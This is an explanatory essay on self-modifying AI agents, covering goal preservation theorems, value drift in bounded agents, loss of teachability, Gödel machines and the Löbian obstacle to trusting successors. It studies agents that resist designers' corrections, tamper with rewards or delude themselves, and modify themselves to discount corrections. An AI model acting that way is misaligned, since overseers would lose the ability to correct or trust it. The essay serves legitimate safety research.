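Suppose an agent that keeps its current goal will earn 0.7 per step, measured by that goal. If it switched to a goal that any outcome satisfies, it would earn 1 per step measured by the new goal, but 0 measured by the old one, which it would stop pursuing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, and counting from the step after the switch, the total is 7 if it keeps its goal. If it switches, the total is 10 measured by the new goal and 0 measured by the old one.

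| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice | Total by the old goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 7 | 10 | Switches | 0 |
| Ignorant | 7 | 7 | Indifferent | 7 or 0 |
| Realistic | 7 | 0 | Keeps | 7 |

The theorem about hedonistic agents covers every case of this kind. A policy that always switches to a utility function with the constant value 1 reaches the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ), so no other policy can be worth more to the agent. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the switch will change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it replace its own utility function by typing a certain command. Its only remaining goal is then to prevent anyone from changing the function back. They call this a survival agent and warn that it could be hard to stop, although a completely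 satisfied program might equally be indifferent to being shut down.

An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so it has no reason either to make a harmful change or to avoid one. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock that damages its computer, because it expects to keep choosing its actions as before, even after the damage.

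The theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro. If the first policy is best by the realistic formula, every policy the agent later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step, showing that an agent that has chosen perfectly so far will not install a successor that would choose badly after some percept, because that successor is worth less than the original policy. The guarantee covers only histories the agent's own actions can lead to, so the agent may still install a successor that would behave terribly after an action the agent never takes.

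Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well, because the realistic formula uses accurate predictions and measures performance by the original goal. I think the more useful lesson is that intelligence alone doesn't lead an agent to protect its goal. The agent has to foresee how a change will affect its later behaviour and judge the outcome by its current goal. A realistic agent that doesn't know an action will modify it is in the same position as an ignorant agent for that action.

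### Earlier models of goal preservation

In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled agents that choose their own next program. They compared four kinds of agent, which seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. According to Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), the agents pick whichever program has the highest expected value, and Orseau and Ring gave no rule for ties.

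In a related paper, Ring and Orseau offered these agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that every kind except the knowledge-seeker would use it. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.7 without the box and 1 with it, and thinks the box exists with probability P. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most 0.7P + (1 − P), assuming full reward in worlds without a box. Using the box is better once P passes about 0.77, and the agent can raise P by exploring.

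The theorem about realistic agents does not rule out reward tampering. A chess program that values reward can keep that goal intact and still tamper with the board program that sends the reward, because this changes the input to its utility function rather than the function itself.

Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, an agent receives a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value of a variable it can observe. It averages 0.875 by watching the world. If it used a "delusion box", which would let it control its own observations, it could only guess and would average 0.5, so it does not use the box. Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples and no general proof. He also notes that in a world without chance events, the agent loses the incentive to keep watching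 once it has learned how that world works.

He then considered whether such an agent might change its utility function so that it would want to delude itself. He proved that the agent will never modify itself if its discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or write its program, and it changes policy only for a strict improvement. The present policy by definition always chooses the best available pair of action and next policy. Another policy could be worth more only if at some point it chose a better action or a better next policy, so no such policy can exist.

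Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result depends heavily on the condition that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. An ignorant agent would also pass Hibbard's test, since it never sees any gain in changing, but without the condition it might harm itself when changing and staying the same look equally good. Their own theorem rules out harmful changes by a realistic agent however it breaks ties.

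Under Hibbard's result, an agent can still improve its predictions. If it rated a new prediction model by the forecasts of its old one, it couldn't recognise an improvement. It has to compare both models with past observations, and the framework already builds that comparison into the agent. Goals are different, because evidence about the world doesn't show which goal is better unless the agent already has a standard for judging goals. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that designers can write changes to the utility function into the agent's definition, so that the agent doesn't choose them.

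### When the protected goal is wrong

Goal preservation is helpful only if the goal is right. If designers make a mistake in the original utility function and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Suppose the agent in the example expects a 20% chance that its designers will immediately replace its current goal, which would then earn nothing. Measured by that goal, the expected value is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 if the agent leaves them able to replace it and 7 if it prevents them, so the agent would give up as much as 1.4 to block the correction.

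Everitt and colleagues give two further cases in which a realistic agent may remove something its designers wanted. One is an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value. The later functions are mistakes when judged by its present one, so the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Designers can avoid this by using a single fixed utility function whose scores depend on the evidence. For example, Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the function weight each goal in a pool of possible goals by what the agent has observed. The agent's goal then stays the same while its estimate of what the goal requires changes. This kind of uncertainty also gives an agent a reason to defer, but specifying the pool correctly is difficult.

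The other case is exploration. Designers often make agents try actions that look slightly worse than the best one, in case the agent's beliefs are wrong. These trials lower expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop making them, and then never discover any errors in its beliefs.

### Small errors that grow

A realistic agent in this model makes no mistakes of reasoning at all. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed that assumption. They studied "ε-optimisers", agents whose plans may fall short of the best possible total by up to a small amount ε. If such an agent can modify itself, the expected loss at step t, compared with going back to the original policy, can be as large as

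min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) ).

This bound grows exponentially until it reaches the most the agent can lose, because the agent discounts future losses. Seen from the start, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent may overlook any loss that counts for less than ε, so later losses can be larger.

With γ = 0.9, the maximum total is 10. Let ε be 0.1, so the agent's initial plan is within 1% of perfect.

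| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 1.02 |
| 45 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. It starts with exactly the right goal but drifts to an extreme degree. The agent is a chain of policies, each handing over to the next. With the numbers in the table, the first 44 policies earn 1 a step and all later ones earn 0, so the agent earns nothing from step 45 onwards. Viewed from the first step, the plan gives up just under 0.1 of a possible 10, which is within the agent's tolerance.

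Less discounting slows the decline but does not prevent it. If γ is 0.99 and the initial plan is again within 1% of perfect, a total loss becomes possible at about step 460.

A fixed policy could also contain an instruction to stop working at step 45, so an agent can fail this way without being able to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one whose decision procedure keeps every later choice within ε of the best. An agent that can replace its decision procedure can also lose whatever kept its errors small. I think this comparison is the right one for an engineer, who may well have tested the original procedure but can't have tested every procedure the agent might install.

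How much the loss matters depends on why the designers made the agent discount the future. If they care much less about later steps, they have lost 1% of what they wanted. If they added the discount factor to keep the calculations manageable, and care about step 100 as much as step 1, they may lose nearly everything. Tětek and colleagues think the second reason is more likely for people who want good long-term performance.

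Tětek and colleagues found a different result for agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too much impatience. For these agents, the option to self-modify doesn't increase the worst-case loss, and the loss doesn't grow with time. The agent judges each successor by the same slightly wrong standard and never installs one that is worse by that standard.

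A constant loss can still be large. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the agent can lose 2 × 0.01/(1 − γ), or 0.2 out of a possible 10. If its probabilities for the next percept are off by 0.01, the bound is about 1.7, and at 0.05 it is about 6.2. The bounds for belief errors may be up to twice the true worst case. The result also requires the error in the utility function to be small in every situation, so it doesn't cover a goal that is nearly right in familiar situations and badly wrong in new ones.

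Tětek and colleagues doubt that an agent in their model could protect itself by remembering that it makes mistakes, because its reasoning about those mistakes is subject to the same error. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own limits would be more reluctant to change itself.

The bounds describe the worst case, so a typical agent may not decline this fast. In the worst case, all the error the agent tolerates goes into one late disaster, whereas real errors might be random and partly cancel out. But a developer who wants a guarantee has to rule out the worst case, and being 99% right at the start isn't enough to do that.

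### Changes that make an agent harder to teach

A change that improves an agent's results may still leave it less able to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension. The agent in the paper learns to label examples from a limited sample. It can change its learning rule, the set of predictors it can represent, its architecture, the computing system it runs on, or the way it selects further changes. It makes a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, which may depend on its score on the available examples, its speed or its costs.

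Wang and colleagues use a standard definition of learnability, under which a set of predictors is learnable if a large enough sample will, with high probability, bring the agent close to the best predictor in the set, whatever the source of the examples. This depends on the set's capacity, which can be measured as the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. They prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole set of predictors that the agent's rule for making changes could lead it to. Limiting the capacity after each change isn't enough, because many sets with limited capacity can have unlimited capacity when combined.

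One example is an agent that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. The agent may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree d can produce any labelling of d + 1 different points. If the agent has 20 labelled numbers to learn from and a polynomial of degree 3 labels all of them correctly, it has probably found a real pattern. At degree 19 it can fit any 20 labels, even ones chosen by coin toss, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will label the next number correctly. Each increase in degree may have improved the score on the sample, and an agent that looks only at that score would have approved them all.

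Wang and colleagues propose a gate that allows a change only if it improves the agent's score on separate validation examples by some minimum margin and keeps the agent's capacity under a cap that depends on how much data it has. They prove that this preserves learnability if all the examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that acts in the world will often break that assumption, since its actions affect what it sees next. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks can often memorise their training examples and still do well on new ones, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn in practice.

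The same researchers applied the idea to human correction a year later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from corrections, new constraints and revised goals after any series of changes that its gate permits. They describe several ways in which an agent could lose this ability while its performance stays good or improves:

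- It drops a concept such as consent or deception from its representations because the concept doesn't help its score.
- It changes its learning rule to give less weight to corrections and more to task reward.
- It adopts a rule for judging changes that rejects any change which would make it easier to correct.
- Its capacity becomes so large that it can treat each correction as a special case, as the polynomial of degree 19 can with 20 examples.

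An agent in this state can keep accepting feedback from people and running its learning procedure without objecting, but the feedback no longer changes how it behaves in other situations.

Only the last item on this list follows directly from the 2025 theorem. An agent that drops the concept of deception reduces its capacity, so it easily passes the theorem's test. It can still find the best predictor it can represent, but that predictor may be useless for spotting deception. The 2026 paper supports the other items with argument and a small experiment.

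Wang and colleagues trained learners on an artificial classification task. Some stopped at a fixed training budget, and others continued to 2.4 times that budget. Accuracy on ordinary test examples was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The researchers then gave each learner the same limited correction and measured how much it improved on unseen related examples. The learners that stopped at the budget improved by 0.50 percentage points, and those that continued improved by 0.44, about 12% less. Per unit of change in the parameters, the learners that continued improved about 23% less.

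This is weak evidence about self-modification. The difference in improvement is 0.06 percentage points, while the spread around each figure is 0.3 to 0.4 points. The learners also didn't choose to train for longer, and the extra training didn't make them more accurate. The experiment illustrates that a learner can become slightly harder to correct without visible loss of ability. Wang and colleagues present it as a toy example and don't claim it shows that their argument holds for advanced systems.

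Wang and colleagues' practical suggestion is still sensible. An overseer can apply the same corrections to the system before and after a proposed change and compare how much its behaviour improves on other cases. The overseer can do this without understanding the change. If the corrections help much less after the change, the gate should reject the change even if performance has gone up. Keeping a system easy to correct may reduce performance somewhat, which Wang and colleagues accept for high-stakes uses. They also insist that the system must not be able to edit the gate, since it could then remove the test along with everything else that lowers its utility.

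### An overseer and a better successor

The models of Everitt, Hibbard and Tětek contain no overseer, so they can't show whether an agent's resistance to correction would succeed. Tětek and colleagues explicitly assume that humans don't correct the agent, and they see their results as another reason to research human correction.

Even a simple overseer would change those results. Suppose someone restores the original policy every ten steps, and that this policy is still within ε of the best each time it restarts. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the loss peaks at 0.1/0.9⁹, or about 0.26, and never climbs towards 10. The overseer needs a backup copy and a clock, but doesn't have to judge any of the changes. But each reset also discards any good changes the agent has made, and the arrangement fails if the agent can reach the backup.

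The models also exclude successors that are better than the agent. They leave out the time and computation that thinking takes, and a perfectly rational agent already knows the best action for every history. The parcel program from the first section would have had no reason to write a new route planner, because it would already have been using the best routes. Vinge's principle does not apply either, because such an agent can work out everything its successor will do. The ε-optimisers are only a little different. As long as the agent stays within ε of the best, no successor can improve on the original policy by more than ε, although a successor may eventually lose everything.

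The theorems of Hibbard and Everitt describe agents that have nothing to gain from modifying themselves, so they are not evidence that advanced AI systems will leave themselves unchanged. Real systems could improve a great deal, because their present methods are slow and often wrong, but they have to use those same methods to judge the replacement. A realistic agent would still want its successor to share its goal, and would need a way to check this without predicting the successor's every action.

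## Agents that demand a proof before they change

A proof is the strictest check an agent could make on its successor. However hard a proof is to find, checking it takes only patience, because every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. An overseer far less capable than the system could therefore check a proof it could never have found. The overseer would still have to judge whether the axioms are true and whether the theorem expresses what people want.

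### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. One part of the program acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The rest searches for proofs about the whole program, including the proof search itself.

The search starts from axioms that the designers supply. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial code is, which events earn rewards or incur costs, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, and a utility function such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The search produces candidate replacement programs together with proofs, and the machine switches to a replacement only when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber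 calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is the expected utility, and t is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. The new program may overwrite everything in the old one, including the proof search. Since u is the machine's present utility function and the calculation accounts for how the new program will behave, the Gödel machine is a realistic agent in Everitt's sense.

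A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of later rewrites. Suppose a rewrite available today would raise the machine's total reward from 100 to 110, but would rule out one that would raise it to 150 and that the search is certain to find tomorrow. Not switching is then worth nearly 150, so the inequality is false and the machine waits. Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for an alternative. He also offers a version with ≥ in place of >, which permits any rewrite provably worth at least as much as not switching.

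The optimality theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a proof. In Schmidhuber's easy case, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that it should skip the set-up and start pressing. The machine doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of changing its program or of keeping it, as long as it can prove which is higher.

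Most decisions are harder. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so a useful rewrite may have no proof. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and remarks that humans couldn't do much in such a case either. A more ordinary difficulty is that the axioms must describe the world in enough detail. The parcel program could prove that a new route planner has a higher expected score only if its axioms about traffic, drivers and weather implied it. If the program tried the planner for a month and the results were good, it would have evidence, but it would need assumptions about how next month resembles this one to turn that evidence into a proof.

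The search can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial search tries out small programs that generate proofs, giving each one running time in proportion to its prior probability. If the programming language has 16 equally likely instructions, a particular 20-instruction program has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁴. The search might have to spend roughly 10²⁴ steps on other programs before running the first step of this one, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber's efficiency guarantee leaves out this factor because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could rewrite its search to be faster, but only after the slow search had found a proof that this was worth doing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a later system, named after Schmidhuber's, that tests modified agents on tasks instead of requiring proofs.

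### What a parent has to prove about its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* summarises research in which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set aside the difficulty of finding proofs and asked what an agent could prove about its successor even if it knew the successor's design perfectly. Their agent acts only after proving that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing important, and its successor follows the same rule.

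Suppose the designers of the parcel program want a guarantee that no lorry will cross a bridge too weak to carry it. Let Safe(r) mean that route r meets this condition. The new planner will choose routes for years, from maps that don't exist yet, with search methods that the old program is too slow to run. By Vinge's principle, the old program can't work out in advance that its successor will take route 14 on Monday and then prove that route 14 is safe. It has to prove something about all routes at once:

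for every route r: if the successor takes r, then Safe(r)

The successor's actions appear only in general terms, in the phrase "for every route". The parent can establish such a statement by examining the design, without simulating the successor to see which routes it picks. For example, it might confirm that the engines start only when the controller has received a valid proof that the route is safe.

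### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents an agent from using the obvious argument for trusting a successor that shares the agent's proof system. That argument is that the successor acts only on proofs, and whatever it can prove is true.

Let T be a proof system that includes at least Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T can express facts about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any such string. "T ⊢ φ" means that T proves the sentence φ, and □φ is the sentence in T's own language that expresses "T proves φ". *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem in an equivalent form:

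if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ. One might expect T to prove this implication for every φ, since it seems to mean only that T proves nothing false.

The derivation uses three properties of provability. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. From □(φ → ψ) and □φ, T can infer □ψ. And T proves □φ → □□φ, which means that whatever is provable is provably provable. The derivation also needs a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ", so that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Gödel's methods for building self-referring sentences give such an L for any φ.

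| Line | What T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L → □(□L → φ) | L implies □L → φ, so a proof of L yields a proof of □L → φ |
| 2 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 1, with provability passing through the implication |
| 3 | □L → □□L | Whatever is provable is provably provable |
| 4 | □L → □φ | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □φ → φ | The assumption of the theorem |
| 6 | □L → φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | L | Line 6 is what L amounts to |
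| 8 | □L | T has just proved L |
| 9 | φ | Lines 6 and 8 |

The derivation works for any sentence φ, so if T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. The case where φ is 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

### The Löbian obstacle

Now let the parcel program and its successor both use T. The parent would like to prove the successor safe as follows:

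1. For every route r: if the successor takes r, then □Safe(r).
2. For every route r: if □Safe(r), then Safe(r).
3. Therefore, for every route r: if the successor takes r, then Safe(r).

The parent can prove line 1 by examining the successor's design, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but line 2 is a problem. If T proved line 2, it would also prove each particular case, □Safe(r) → Safe(r). By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(r) for every route, including one that sends a 40-tonne lorry over a footbridge. A reliable T can't prove that such a route is safe, so it can't prove line 2.

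This is the Löbian obstacle. The parent rejects its successor, or at least can't justify approving it, even though it knows the successor has the same axioms, the same rules and a flawless proof checker. If the parent could prove for itself that every available route is safe, line 2 would cause no trouble, but then it wouldn't need the successor's judgement.

The mathematician Nik Weaver shows in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the same thing happens when a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. If the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs in order to act, the machine can't act on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can establish in advance that the proof will pass. Sometimes even that is impossible, because the proof is too long for any computer to produce,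 although the machine can prove that it exists and write a program that would print it.

A machine that builds an assistant could check each of the assistant's proofs as it arrives, which would be inconvenient but tolerable. If the machine instead replaces itself, it is no longer there to check its successor's proofs. An overseer could check them, but would have to keep pace with everything the successor does.

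The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove from those axioms. This matters when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worthwhile. But a faster search would also bring later rewrites sooner, and the machine can't prove the general claim that every rewrite backed by a proof is an improvement, so it would need some other argument that faster searching is good.

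### Giving each successor a weaker system

A proof system can justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let each later system Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because the assumption it needs is about T₂, not its own system. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain ends there, because an agent that uses T₀ can't approve another that uses T₀.

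The successors also lose mathematical ability. Each agent in the chain can prove less than the one before, although the agents are supposed to become more capable. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after most cuts. For any particular height of hydra, PA proves that the player eventually wins, whichever heads the player cuts. PA can't prove this for all heights at once, but T₁ can.

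Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't prevent the chain from ending. A system that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can justify trusting any of them, but its successor has to use a particular one. If that is T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, the chain can continue for at most a million more generations. Mathematicians can define levels far beyond the first infinite one, but any descending sequence of levels still ends after a finite number of steps.

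*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* reports that researchers know a fair amount about how to make agents tile with proofs if the chain of successors is finite. For some purposes, a long finite chain may be enough. Designers who expect a thousand rewrites could start with T₁₀₀₀, and T₉₉₉ would probably settle any question about bridges that T₁₀₀₀ does. However, they would have to fix the maximum number of rewrites in advance, and a trivial patch could use up a level just as a major redesign does.

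A limit on the chain also prevents endless delay. Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, and the agent can either press it or leave the job to a successor with the same goal and the same choice. If every agent in an unlimited chain trusts the next to get the job done, each can leave it to the next, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers at MIRI called this the procrastination paradox. It shows that an agent can trust its successors too much as well as too little.

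### Partial remedies

If each system has an axiom saying that the next one up, instead of the next one down, proves only truths, the simplest version is inconsistent. In that version, all the systems have the same form. T₀ has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axiom about T₂, and the sequence never ends. Successors lose no strength, but adding one to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. So T₀ can prove that its own theorems are theorems of T₁, and hence that they are true. By Löb's theorem, it then proves everything.

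Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper fixes this by attaching a condition to each step. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than PA. If ZF is consistent, every number meets the condition, and a program can check any particular number. But T₀ can't prove that every number meets it, so T₀ can't raise all the indices at once, which prevents the collapse.

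The drawback is that T₀ concludes that ZF contains a contradiction, which few mathematicians believe. T₀ can prove that the collapse would follow if the condition were true of every number, so it infers that the condition fails for some number, and such a failure would mean that ZF is inconsistent. The agents can go on approving successors forever without falling below the strength of PA, but they are wrong about set theory, and a decision that depended on it could be wrong too.

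Fallenstein's remedy, parametric polymorphism, uses the same proof system in every generation. It adds to the language a symbol, k, for a whole number that the axioms never specify. Under a new axiom, if k is greater than 0, whatever the system proves about k is true of k − 1. If the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude, provided that k is greater than 0, that the successor's actions are safe for k − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, so the whole plan is safe for k steps, which is the same standard that the successor will apply.

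The designers can show that this system is consistent. If k is 0, the new axiom adds nothing, and if the axioms are true for any given value of k, they are also true for the next, so they are true for every value. The designers can therefore make k as large as they like and conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps. The agent can't draw that conclusion because it doesn't know what k is, or even whether k is greater than 0. Its trust in its successor always depends on a number that corresponds to nothing in its world, so it would be hard to say what such an agent believes.

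Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work of this kind in the report that MIRI announced in 2015. They thought that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but that proofs were the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor. In the same year, MIRI's *New paper* described how Ramana Kumar and Fallenstein tried to bring a related remedy, model polymorphism, to working software. They used HOL (higher-order logic), a system in which computers check mathematical proofs. Kumar had shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory, and he and Fallenstein showed that it contains a model of set theory if a simpler axiom is true. The added axiom is needed because HOL can't prove its own consistency any more than PA can.

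They planned to build toy agents inside the proof checker next. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy published reviews of MIRI's research, and one reviewer placed this project in the "high-risk-high-reward quadrant". The reviewer noted that nobody seemed to have built a working checker for the proof system inside HOL. MIRI agreed and said unpolished software had slowed its progress.

Weaver's approach changes the conditions under which a machine may act. If a machine may act when it has proved A, its designers could also let it act when it has proved that A is provable. This handles the honest assistant, but other cases remain. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either part. It should be free to act, since either part would permit the action, but the rule doesn't allow it. The machine might also prove that, for every number n, it can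 prove A(n), yet be unable to prove "A(n) is true for every n". Even unlimited further work might not help in that case.

Weaver therefore adds the notion of an "assertible" sentence, one that has a perfect rational justification. His extended system proves, in a single statement, that all its own theorems are assertible. He also shows that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. Designers can then let the machine act on anything it proves assertible, which covers all the cases above.

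In return, the machine can no longer infer that a sentence is true because it is assertible. It must also reason about assertibility without the law of excluded middle, the rule that a sentence is either true or not true. Weaver shows that allowing either would lead to contradictions, because the system can contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not assertible". His guarantee also covers only arithmetic, and a proof that a bridge will bear a lorry needs other axioms, which may be false.

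*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem beyond mathematics. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers model agents with standard logics of knowledge and belief. These logics have the same three properties as provability, and they become inconsistent if the agent can also form sentences like L. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency and still give a plausible account of human knowledge and belief. Any such replacement has to give something up. Without the rule that leads from □φ to □□φ, for example, an agent could know something without knowing that it knows it.

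### A program that likes chocolate

A simple model lets us compare rules for accepting a successor. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or, given the source code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its replacement. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on without end. Otherwise it is a loser. X can also find out whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves any given sentence, however long the proof, so the model leaves out the difficulty of searching for proofs.

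All the programs below say yes to chocolate. They differ in which replacements they accept.

| X accepts Y if | Outcome |
|---|---|
| (never) | X wins but can't change |
| Y is an exact copy of X | X wins but can't change even one redundant line |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | X wins but refuses its own copy |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | X accepts every program and loses |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | X wins and accepts its own copy |

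The program that demands a proof of winning refuses its own copy because PA, if consistent, can't prove that the program is a winner. If it could, PA could also prove that every program it can prove to be a winner really is one. For example, PA can prove that a program that always refuses chocolate is a loser, so it would also have to prove that it never proves that program is a winner. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

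A weaker standard would have X accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". X could then accept its own copy, but it would also accept any other Y, including one that refuses chocolate. By definition, a winner accepts only winners, so PA can prove that "X accepts Y" implies "if X is a winner, Y is a winner". If PA proves that X accepts Y, it therefore also proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner", and so X accepts Y. PA can prove this as well, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts Y.

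The last rule avoids this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, neither can Y. X can't lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. If PA's proofs are correct, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. Then the programs it accepts can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on for any number of steps.

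X doesn't have to prove that PA is correct, because only the people who analyse X use that assumption. X only needs to compare itself with Y. Schmidhuber's target theorem is also a comparison, and a proof that a replacement is no worse can be much easier to find than a proof that it is good. But a comparison preserves whatever faults the first program has. If X contained an error that led to a loss at step seven, it could accept a replacement with the same error.

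The chocolate model also doesn't reward a program for being more capable than the one it replaces. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* describes a harder game with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, an agent must answer a mathematical question and design the agent for the next round. The questions are too hard to answer in advance, but each has a PA proof that an agent can find in the time allowed.

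The post's solution is an agent that hands all its work to another program before it reads the question. Using PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent, the agent finds a program that searches for PA proofs, answers the question and names the original agent as its successor. Because the agent's choice doesn't depend on the question, it will make the same choice in every round. It can therefore prove, without solving its successors' questions, that they will all do well.

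The post calls this cheating because the agent has only found a roundabout way to copy itself. A commenter suggested that the method might permit some improvements if each agent uses its stronger assumptions only in ways that the previous agent can predict and simulate. The commenter recognised that this could seriously limit self-improvement. The agents could answer questions in ways their predecessors did not predict, but they could not choose successors that way, and a more capable system ought to be better at both tasks.

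### Whether a safe design needs general trust

MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) covers the obstacle and MIRI's workshops on it. A graduate student who had worked on checking programs for errors objected that a safe system doesn't need to solve this problem, because an AI system chooses its own replacement and can choose one that is easy to check. It might divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every group that could follow each of the others, including some that never would in fact. A program can then check all the possible sequences. More generally, designers could require a proof of safety with every proposed change. The system would have to reject safe changes that can't be proved safe, but the student didn't think this was a great loss.

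Fallenstein replied that requiring a proof of safety is the obvious strategy, and that the obstacle arises from it. The student trusted the first system because it would change only after proving the change safe, and a change proved safe would be safe. The first system can't apply this reasoning to its own successor. The obstacle has little to do with undecidability, the fact that no program can settle every question about all other programs. Even when the successor's rule for accepting changes is simple and fully understood, the first system can't prove that following the rule leads to safe results.

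Fallenstein also doubted that direct checking would be enough for a long series of changes. The first system might examine its replacement in detail, but it can't examine the millionth system, which its predecessor will design using principles nobody has discovered yet. The only available argument for the millionth system's safety is that each system builds only safe successors. The first system needs to be able to make this argument too.

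Another critic illustrated the dispute with a robot arm that bakes cakes in a closed box. The box also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any action with more than a negligible chance of pressing it. The robot may propose changes to its own code, subject to the same veto. If it proposes to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same output, the module should be able to approve the change by comparing the two routines directly. The obstacle becomes serious when the robot proposes a better safety module, one that would correctly allow movements the present module has to veto. The present module can't check the new module's future judgements one by one, and Löb's theorem prevents it from trusting them all just because each comes with a proof.

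Many useful changes resemble the sorting routine, so the student was right that proof-based self-modification could achieve much without general trust. Designers could also keep the safety module fixed and let the system improve everything else, if they accept that the module will never improve. This would be a real drawback if the rest of the system became far more capable than the module, because the module would then be like a weak overseer.

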